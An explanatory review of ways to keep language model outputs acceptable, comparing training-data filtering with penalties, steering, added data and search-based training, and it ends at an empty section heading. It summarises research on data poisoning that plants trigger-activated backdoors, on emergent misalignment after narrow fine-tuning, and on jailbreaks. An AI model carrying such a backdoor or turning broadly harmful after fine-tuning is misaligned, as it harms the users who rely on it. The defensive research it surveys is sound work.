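# Regularising language model outputs to be acceptable regardless of the training data used

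## Why constrain a model's outputs instead of its training data?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, and it reproduces the patterns of that writing, including insults, private details, faulty code and false claims. Developers can clean the data so that the model doesn't learn the unwanted patterns, or they can constrain what the model produces, regardless of its training data.

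Constraining a model's outputs is a form of regularisation. In machine learning, the word usually means a penalty added to a training objective, but here it more broadly means any constraint on outputs that does not come from fitting the data. An output is acceptable if it meets a stated standard, and U is the set of outputs that fail it. People disagree about what the standard should be and who should set it. Most technical researchers take some standard as given and try to keep the model's outputs out of U.

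A constraint on a model's outputs often comes from a second model or a trained filter, which had training data of its own. It is therefore worth checking whether each method removes the dependence on data or just moves it to a trusted model, a filter, or whoever wrote the rule.

### How bad text gets from the data into the output

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe the models as machines for calculating probabilities. Given a prompt, the model calculates how probable each token is as the next one, picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the finished text y. The probability of the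 whole text is then a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A language model is therefore a probability distribution over complete texts, though there are too many to list. Adding up p(y | x) over every text y in U gives p(U | x), the probability of an unacceptable answer to the prompt x.

Training adjusts the model so that the text in the dataset gets as high a probability as possible. For any one context, the best fit is simply the frequency in the data. Suppose a certain phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training text and an insult follows it 30 times. The best-fitting model gives the insult a probability of 3% after that phrase. This sounds small, but a popular model answers similar prompts over and over, and across 100 independent answers the chance of at least one insult is about 95%. (Real models fit imperfectly and generalise between contexts,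 so they may smooth the insult away, or produce one after a phrase that no insult ever followed.)

The model in this example does what its training objective rewards, but the objective is wrong. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) makes the same diagnosis and adds some less obvious cases. Models tend to complete buggy code with more bugs and to agree with whatever view the prompt expresses, because passages in the training text tend to be followed by similar ones. Some of these failures get worse as the model gets better at prediction.

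*Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), treats flawed training data as a case of misspecification, meaning a gap between what a designer intends and what the designer implements. A designer can misspecify the data as easily as a reward. Collecting and auditing text on the necessary scale costs too much, so designers take an existing dataset that does not capture exactly what they want the model to predict. The paper's example is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had tried to improve the archive with a classifier that scored each page by its similarity to WebText, a curated collection. But other researchers had found signs of bias in WebText too, so similarity to it was a questionable measure of quality.

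Kenton and colleagues expected most filters to be imperfect in this way, and they traced the offensive and discriminatory outputs of models at the time to the training data. They also mention doctors who, without malicious intent, tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients and saw it encourage a mock patient who asked about suicide. Three years later, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, still listed insufficient data filters among the field's open problems.

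### The case for cleaning the data

If bad data cause bad outputs, the obvious fix is to remove the data, and this works very well for one kind of bad output. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they used a harmless proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens each.

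Their filter had two stages. The first let through any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist of technical terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then review the rest. The strictest version left out the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

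On a version of the test that does not let the model compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. More impressively, they resisted the team's attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The resistance lasted up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, often fewer. The best rival method, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous material, wore off quickly even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

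O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run more. They hope instead that the price of good material for the attack will limit attackers, since the proxy questions and documents cost their makers over $200,000.

In a follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Part of their motivation was that GPT-2 had unexpectedly learned some French from occasional French sentences quoted on English pages. A document filter must either keep such fragments or discard a lot of good English with them. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering increased the computation needed to reach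 a given fit to medical text by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both factors grew with model size, as a developer would want. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, contrary to the common worry that a model must know about a subject to refuse questions about it.

Industrial practice looks cruder than this research. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual approach as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from certain addresses or with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future work. As well as filtering the data,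 the developer then trained a separate model for safety and merged its behaviour into the final model.

### Where cleaning the data falls short

Biology facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, unlike rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier projects that filtered out toxic and harmful text and produced models that were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering can suppress knowledge but not propensities, because a model doesn't need particular documents to learn to be nasty.

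*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against simply removing harmful data to make a model behave. The study trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, of which a classifier marked 5.5% as harmful. One model learned nothing from the harmful documents. Others kept them, but with short first-person comments inserted, in which a second model assessed the text against a written list of principles. An equal quantity of harmless text also got comments. All the models trained with comments were better than both the filtered model and one trained on the unaltered data at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. When the comments ran through the whole of pretraining, the models also followed the principles better and chose more safely in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training.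 These two gains largely vanished when the comments came only at the end of pretraining. The method still controls the training data, and it relies on the commenting model and on whoever wrote the principles.

Removing text from the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a question about a biology paper along with its abstract, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could presumably find such abstracts itself.

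In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code, and it went on to give harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code, such as "I am bored". Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the source of this summary of the experiment, lists later datasets that produce the effect without any code, such as risky financial advice.

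Their new experiment is more troubling for anyone who hopes to screen fine-tuning data. They built two datasets of human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on the downvoted answers did more damage, but the upvoted answers, which a reviewer would surely have approved, also led to broad misalignment. The result needs repeating, since it comes from a workshop paper and other language models did the grading. The damage was also uneven, with average harmlessness scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, so a tester who asked the wrong questions might miss the problem. Changing the pace of learning did not help in the one case they examined. Separate experiments would have to test whether a penalty during fine-tuning does better.

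Zhang and colleagues turned to human answers to rule out subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A model trained on text generated by another model can take on that model's traits, even when the text has no visible connection with them, so screening the text for content cannot catch this. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues predicted that machine-written text would end up in training sets, though they worried instead that models would grow more confident in their own mistakes.

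The cases so far have been accidental, but training data can also be poisoned deliberately. An attacker plants documents in the data so that the model learns some behaviour, often a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, say 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The intended result was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves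 normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same held in fine-tuning, where the team planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

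Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training, and further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. Gibberish is also a mild harm. But if 250 documents are enough, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99% of them would need to plant 25,000, which is one in 20,000 of the about 500 million documents in the corpus of Minder and colleagues. A filter could therefore be good at reducing the overall amount of toxic text and still fail to stop this attack. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the planted text never contains the target behaviour.

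Filtering training data also has drawbacks. According to Ji and colleagues, one filtered dataset made a model less likely to produce harmful text but worse on standard tests, and keyword filters have removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minority groups. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computation, the usual quality filters stop mattering and models trained on raw Common Crawl eventually do better. The study measured performance, not safety, and the amounts of computation it projects are huge (up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations). If it is right, the richest developers may have a commercial reason not to filter.

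The main difference between the two approaches is what someone has to judge. To clean a dataset, a person or a classifier must predict how each document will affect a model, and the upvoted chemistry answers suggest that nobody can do this reliably. To constrain outputs, they must recognise an unacceptable output, which is also hard, but they can examine the output directly.

### What "regardless of the training data" can mean

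The phrase is ambiguous, and a method that deserves it in one sense may not in another.

"Regardless of the training data" can mean regardless of the fine-tuning data. This reading suits someone who trusts the original model but worries about later fine-tuning, as a company might if it lets customers fine-tune its model on their own files. The fine-tuned model can then be compared with the original. *Deep Ignorance* gives a partial guarantee of acceptable outputs after fine-tuning, for one body of knowledge and a limited amount of tampering.

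"Regardless of the training data" can also mean regardless of the pretraining data. If the original model may contain a backdoor, staying close to it preserves the backdoor, so the constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as a different model, a filter or a rule.

Read literally, though, "regardless of the training data used" means regardless of any data, including the data used to train the other model or the filter. Very few methods meet this standard, but a hand-written rule enforced by a program does, if we trust the person who wrote it.

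Claims also differ in strength, and the weakest is that outputs are better on average. For example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and trained small models of 124 million parameters on all of the text, including the bad sentences. When the models wrote only from the "good" marker, the average toxicity score of their text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. They also held up better than ordinary models over ten rounds of hostile prompts. But the same classifier tagged the data and graded the results, so the result now depends on the classifier instead of the dataset. An average is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to the worst prompt.

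A stronger claim is a proven upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable output, p(U | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x. This bound is called a certificate. If ε is one in a million, a service that gives ten million answers a day may still produce ten unacceptable ones daily.

The strongest claim is that a model will never produce an unacceptable output, or p(U | x) = 0. Ji and colleagues argued in 2023 that not even the most advanced controls could guarantee this. They still seem to be right about harm in general, but their view is too pessimistic for some narrower standards. For example, a program can guarantee that a text contains no digits by never allowing a token with a digit in it. That standard is trivial, and much of the difficulty lies in providing similar guarantees for standards people care about.

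### Penalties, hard constraints and distance from a trusted model

A penalty is a cost that makes unacceptable outputs less likely without forbidding them. Go back to the phrase that an insult follows 3% of the time, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the insult. Ordinary training minimises the first two terms below. The third is the penalty, with a weight λ that the developer chooses:

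−0.03 ln p − 0.97 ln(1 − p) + λp

Without the penalty, the minimum is at 3%. With λ = 1 it moves to about 1.5%, and with λ = 10 to about 0.27%. No finite λ brings it to zero, since the first term grows without limit as p approaches zero. A penalty of this form can therefore make the insult less likely, but can't rule it out while the model has to fit data that contains it.

A hard constraint assigns zero probability to every output in the forbidden set U. In principle, this only requires deleting the texts in U and dividing the probability of each remaining text by 1 − p(U | x), so that the probabilities sum to one. In practice, nobody can list U. And if the model puts all its probability on U, nothing is left to rescale, so the system has to abstain by returning no answer.

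Often a developer cannot describe U at all but does have a model whose behaviour seems all right. This is the reference model, and papers also call it a base, safe, anchor or guide model. The idea is to hold the other model's outputs close to it, which requires a measure of distance. Two are in common use. Write p for the model and q for the reference, both for the same prompt. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between them, over outputs drawn from p:

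KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The max divergence, also called the Rényi divergence of order infinity, is the largest log ratio over any single output:

D_max(p ‖ q) = max over y of ln [p(y) / q(y)]

An average can be small even when the maximum is large. We can see this by comparing two pairs of models with only two possible outputs, one acceptable and one not.

| | Unacceptable output under q | Unacceptable output under p | KL divergence | Max divergence |
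|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 2.30 |
| Pair B | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.082 | 9.21 |

For pair A the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.144, and the max divergence is ln 10. Pair B has a smaller KL divergence, even though its unacceptable output is ten thousand times as likely as under the reference, compared with ten times in pair A. This increase adds little to the KL divergence because KL is an average over outputs and the unacceptable output is still rare.

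The max divergence gives a guarantee directly. If D_max(p ‖ q) is at most k, then no output is more than eᵏ times as likely under p as under q, and so p(U | x) ≤ eᵏ × q(U | x). With k = 2.30, an unacceptable output is at most ten times as likely under p as under q. But this bound is useful only if the reference q rarely gives unacceptable answers. If q gives them a fifth of the time, the bound is 200%, which rules nothing out. The bound holds whatever data trained p, but it still depends on the data that trained q, because they affect q(U | x).

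### Where a constraint can act

During training, a developer can add a penalty to the objective, either for unacceptable outputs or for distance from a reference model. The constraint then becomes part of the model's parameters, so it requires no extra computation when the model is in use. However, it is subject to the trade-off described above, and later fine-tuning may undo it.

During generation, a separate procedure alters the choice of each token without changing the model's parameters. It can exclude tokens that would break a rule, or mix in the probabilities of another model. Hard constraints are best suited to this stage. However, the procedure has to act on unfinished text, when a sentence that will become unacceptable may still look harmless.

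A filter can check the complete text and block it if it is unacceptable, or the system can generate new answers until one passes. This works even when nobody can inspect the model's internals. It takes more computation, and a strict filter will also block some acceptable answers.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can constrain it during training, while it selects tokens, or by filtering the finished output. Once the company publishes the parameters, anyone can run a copy without the token rules or the final filter, and can use fine-tuning to undo much of what training put in. O'Brien and colleagues returned to the training data because of this problem. If a model never learned something, users can't recover that knowledge by removing a safeguard, though they can teach it to the model with enough of the right text.

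## Can a penalty during fine-tuning cancel the effect of bad data?

Nobody can reliably predict which fine-tuning data will damage a model, so a developer might leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to stop the model from learning the wrong thing. Researchers tried penalties on language models for narrower problems several years before anyone described emergent misalignment.

### Two early penalties

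Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, noticed that GPT-2 wrote more positive text about a friend who was a baker than about a friend who was an accountant. They wanted the sentiment of the text not to depend on the occupation, country or name in the prompt. Measuring this directly during training would have meant generating a large sample of text for every prompt, which takes too much computation, so they penalised a difference inside the model instead. For each prompt, they made a copy with a different occupation. They then added a penalty to the usual training loss, equal to λ times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. In a second version, a small classifier first extracted the sentiment from both representations, so that only differences in sentiment were penalised.

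Both versions reduced the bias. With the second, the human-rated gap in sentiment between text about designers and text about accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056. But a model can satisfy the first version by ignoring the occupation, and this happened to some extent. Under the strongest penalty, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 1.8% in the model trained on news. The standard measure of how well a model predicts text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the loss. The classifier in the second version was more targeted, but it learned from labels produced by a commercial sentiment service, and Huang and colleagues warned that such services may have biases of their own.

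*Tensor Networks for Probabilistic Sequence Modeling* (Miller, Rabusseau and Terilla, 2021) describes a more exact penalty. It uses a tensor network, a kind of model borrowed from quantum physics. The model has a matrix for each character and scores a string by multiplying the matrices together. Because scoring involves no other operations, a developer can add up the scores of all strings that match a pattern, even if there are infinitely many, to get the pattern's exact probability. The developer can then add this probability to the loss. If the pattern is "any text that contains one of these abusive phrases", the penalty is p(U) itself, and the developer doesn't need to sample any bad outputs.

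Miller and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. They tried their penalty only on a set of about 4,000 email addresses, where a term favouring the correct format raised the proportion of correctly formatted samples from 35.4% to 37.2%. When they instead restricted sampling to strings in the correct format, every sample had that format, as their theorem guarantees. Ordinary neural language models have no comparable shortcut for calculating p(U), and Miller and colleagues acknowledged that tensor networks were still hard to scale up.

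### Five safeguards against emergent misalignment

Neither of these penalties would help a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and doesn't know what is in their files. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five safeguards for such a company. They assumed the original model was safe, so "regardless of the training data" here means regardless of the fine-tuning data.

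Their four harmful datasets contained insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They trained on 5,400 of the 6,000 examples in each. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and they repeated the central experiments on the 32-billion-parameter version. They used LoRA, a common and efficient method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

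The first safeguard is the KL penalty. Write θ for the parameters of the model in training and θ₀ for those of the original model. The loss is

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀)

The first term, the cross-entropy, is the average negative log probability the model gives to the tokens of the training answers, so it falls as the model learns the data. The second term is the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same training data. Calculating this divergence needs little extra memory, because switching off the added parameters restores the original model.

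The second safeguard has the same form but compares the two models' activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as a model reads the training text. The penalty is λ times the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

The third method, preventive steering, deliberately pushes the model towards bad behaviour during fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer a set of questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be helpful. They subtracted the average activations under the second instruction from those under the first to get a "persona vector", a direction inside the model that corresponds to evil behaviour. During fine-tuning, they added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at one layer. Because the vector already makes the model behave badly, the training data should put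 less pressure on the parameters to do so. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model should go back to behaving well.

Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle, but uses written instructions. During training, the model's standing instructions are "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The bad answers then fit the instructions, so training puts less pressure on the model to give such answers by default. In use, the model gets its ordinary instructions.

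The last safeguard mixes harmless examples into the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues took them from WildGuardMix, a dataset of mostly machine-written requests and answers, and tried adding between 1% and 50%. They compared random examples with examples chosen by a score. To calculate the score, they needed several models that they had deliberately misaligned, as well as an aligned one. For each example, let L_mis be the average loss of the misaligned models on the answer and L_al the loss of the aligned model. The score is

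s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps answers with a very low L_al from dominating the ranking. Suppose that L_al is 0.5 and L_mis is 0.9 for one example. Leaving out ε, it scores 0.8. Another example, with losses of 2.0 and 2.4, has the same gap but scores only 0.2. High scores go to answers that an aligned model would readily give and a misaligned one would not. Many of these turned out to be refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the final version of the method discarded any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

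### Which safeguards worked

To test for emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored under 30 for alignment but over 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored under 50 for coherence. They also asked questions in the same field as the training data, to see whether the model had still learned what the data taught. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

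| Safeguard | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, questions in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Distance between activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering (α = 5) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
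| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Penalising the distance between activations did not help. Results were similar whether the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.01 or 1, so even the largest weight may have been too small to matter. Steering and selected data did best on general questions, and the KL penalty did almost as well. For comparison, the model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time before any fine-tuning.

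Small differences in the table don't mean much, because each figure comes from a single training run per dataset and one language model did the grading. When Kaczér and colleagues regraded some of the answers with GPT-4o, the scores shifted but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment can change substantially when the same answers are graded with a different judge or cut-off. The difference between 0.8% and 1.0% is therefore not a good reason to prefer steering to selected data, but a fall from 18.8% to about 1% is harder to attribute to the judge.

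Kaczér and colleagues want the last column to stay high, since they treat narrow misalignment as relatively harmless and use it to check that the customer's data still have an effect. This is an odd measure of success, because the column counts things like bad medical advice. With selected data, the model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about the same as with no safeguard. If bad medical advice is in U, the method stopped the harm from spreading but did not reduce the harm that the data directly taught. The KL penalty lowered the rate to 36%, which is still hardly acceptable.

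### Why the KL penalty helps and hinders

The KL penalty discourages a model from departing from its original behaviour, and a malicious persona is a large departure. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on similar data without a penalty and found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the training data fell. A penalty that keeps the model from fitting the data closely should therefore also limit misalignment.

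The results for different weights partly support this explanation. On the medical data, a λ of 0.03 roughly halved misalignment on general questions, from 19.8% to 10.3%, and left bad medical answers at 53%. With λ at 0.1 the figures were 1.6% and 36%, and with λ at 0.3 they were zero and 7%. At 0.3, the model was safe mostly because it had learned little from the customer's data. At 0.1, it lost most of the general misalignment but kept more than half of the narrow kind, so the penalty does more than block learning.

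The KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change is bad. Suppose the training data always have the same token in some context. If the original model gave that token a probability of one half, raising it to one adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the KL divergence at that point. If the original probability was one in a million, raising it to one adds about 13.8. The increase is the same whether the unlikely token begins an insult or the correct answer to a new kind of problem.

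Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task to expose this weakness. The model had to simplify expressions in which the symbols had been redefined. In one version, plus and times swapped meanings, so that 4 + 2 was 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 30% of these problems right. With the KL penalty it got none, the same as before fine-tuning. The other safeguards caused no comparable problem, and the KL penalty did no harm on arithmetic with the usual symbols.

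A company might care more about customers who need a rare language than about arithmetic with scrambled symbols, so Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The KL penalty did not hurt here. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, up from zero before training. In this task the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so perhaps the original model already gave the right words a fair probability and failed mainly on the exact form of the answer. The paper leaves open how often real tasks resemble the scrambled arithmetic. If a company cannot tell in advance which tasks do, a KL penalty for all customers would make fine-tuning fail for some of them without an obvious reason.

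### Why steering can stop a model from learning

Steering passed the arithmetic and Faroese tests, and in Faroese it beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 7 percentage points. It failed under reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a reward for each. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with the strength used in the other experiments, it fell to 38%.

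The likely reason is that in ordinary fine-tuning the dataset supplies the answers, so the model trains on the correct answer whatever the vector does to its activations. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it. The vector pushes it towards bad behaviour while it is writing, and if nearly every attempt is wrong, it has little to learn from. Reward did collapse during the steered runs. Inoculation prompting left accuracy at 91%, so an instruction to be evil must disturb the model less than the vector does. The KL penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, to 88%, though stronger penalties did more damage.

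A related technique removes suspect directions from the model's activations during training instead of adding one. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues used it in 2025 to reduce misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. The same study found that the breadth of the misalignment depends on whether fine-tuning trains a few added parameters or all of the model's parameters. Kaczér and colleagues trained only a few added parameters, so their figures may not carry over to a company that retrains the whole model.

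### The best safeguard was more data

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding selected data is currently the best safeguard, because it reduced general misalignment and still let the model learn everything else they tried to teach it. Their explanation is plausible. A model that drifts towards a malicious persona gets worse at predicting the selected answers, so its loss on them rises and training pushes it back. Learning Faroese does not raise that loss, provided the model can still give sensible answers in English. The selected data therefore mostly resist drift towards a malicious persona, while the KL penalty resists every kind of change.

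Randomly chosen data also worked, but it made more of the model's answers incoherent. When the team added random examples equal to 20% of the legal advice data, a third of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 13% when it added the same amount of selected examples. The random examples were in a style the model would not have used itself. Much of the incoherence disappeared when the original model rewrote the answers to the randomly chosen requests.

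The advantage of selected data is less clear in the larger model. Fine-tuning it without a safeguard produced misaligned answers to 30% of general questions, averaged over the four datasets. Adding 5% selected data reduced this to 4.5%, hardly better than the 5.2% for random data. The KL penalty reduced it to 2.8%, and steering to 0.6%. Adding 50% selected data matched steering, but the company then has to pay for 50% more training. With steering, however, the larger model learned almost nothing of what three of the datasets taught. For example, bad answers to medical questions fell from 64% to 3%. Whether this is a benefit or a drawback again depends on whether one wants the model to learn such things.

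The most successful method works by changing the training data, so the model's general behaviour still depends on data, but on the company's rather than the customer's. Someone must supply a clean dataset, an aligned model and several misaligned models, which have to be trained on bad data. The company controls all of these, which is better than having to trust every customer. It also doesn't need to know the customer's data in advance. To protect against insecure code, Kaczér and colleagues selected examples using only models misaligned on legal, medical and security advice, and misalignment still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%.

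### How long the protection lasts

Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, showed that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after a small amount of training without the penalty. Their explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment, because a model can reach it with smaller changes to its parameters and the result is more stable. The penalty keeps the model away from this solution but does not make it harder to reach, so training moves the model towards it once the penalty is removed.

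*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar problem with a more targeted penalty. It identified a few internal features that control misaligned behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, with no loss on the intended task. But when fine-tuning went on for long enough, the misalignment returned even with the penalty still in place. The evidence suggests that it returned through other features or layers.

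If long training is the problem, a developer could stop sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this by saving models every five steps during a short fine-tuning run on insecure code. On average, 93% of the task learning happened before any misalignment appeared. Choosing an earlier version of the model could have avoided 71% of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early takes little compute and requires no reference model. However, the developer has to test for misalignment to know when to stop, and in the other 29% of cases no early version was good enough. Stopping early also offers no protection if a customer later trains the model on more data.

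Measurements of recovery also need care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a handful of good examples could repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from the length of the answers in the data. With the lengths evened out, models could go back and forth between misalignment and recovery as the training data changed. Answer length might also exaggerate the benefit of any method that adds good examples, including the selected data above, so those experiments would be worth repeating with answers of equal length.

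### Searching for bad outputs

None of these safeguards directly lowers the probability of a particular bad output. Reinforcement learning can, because it makes low-scoring answers less likely, but only after the model has produced them. As the model improves, it produces fewer of them and so gets fewer corrections. A failure that occurs once in a million answers may never come up in training.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to search for the bad outputs. They begin with a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They then define a new distribution over answers:

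σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × e^(−β r(x, y))

Here p is the model to be improved, and β controls how strongly σ favours low scores. Suppose p gives a good answer, with a score of 5, 99.9% of the time, and a bad answer, with a score of −5, the remaining 0.1%. With β = 1, the bad answer has a probability of about 96% under σ. The factor p(y | x) keeps the search on answers that the model might give, since suppressing outputs it would never produce has no benefit.

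Nobody can sample from σ exactly, because that would mean adding up the scores of all possible texts. The second model therefore learns to approximate it, and a weighting step corrects some of the remaining error. Zhao and colleagues trained the second model with a version of the KL divergence that is large when it misses some type of bad answer that σ includes, so that it would find many kinds of failure and not just the most common one. Each training step then raises the main model's expected reward in the usual way and, with a weight α, lowers the log probability of the bad answers that the second model has found. σ changes with the main model, so the search moves on to whatever bad answers are still likely.

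Their first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of bad outputs exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every continuation containing a word from a hand-written list, mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe it kept falling and ended up much lower, with almost the same average reward. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, but they measured the results with the word list, so the improvement was not only in the classifier's scores.

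The other experiments used models with 135 million and about a billion parameters, answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens, and 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke bad answers. Here an answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers, mainly where that rate was already low. It updated the main model half as many times, because the search used the rest of the computation. Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated method that appends a string of odd tokens to a prompt to draw out a bad answer. The attacks seemed to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the test used only ten prompts.

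These gains may not carry over to a large commercial model. The training included a fairly strong KL penalty towards the original model, which left little to gain from further ordinary training. With a weaker penalty, standard methods that used the same computation for twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues still expect RePULSe to overtake them if training runs long enough, but lacked the computing power to test this. They add that the search may work poorly when the original model rarely misbehaves, since the second model then has few bad answers to learn from. If the search does succeed with a capable model, the developer will have a second model built to produce harmful text, and someone could steal that model.

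RePULSe needs a reward model that can identify bad answers, but it does not need a clean dataset of good ones. The larger experiments used the same reward model to guide the search, train the main model and classify answers as bad. If the reward model wrongly gives a harmful answer a high score, the search will tend to miss that answer and the rest of the training will make it more likely.

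## Does closeness to a trusted model hold up when a model is trained for reward?

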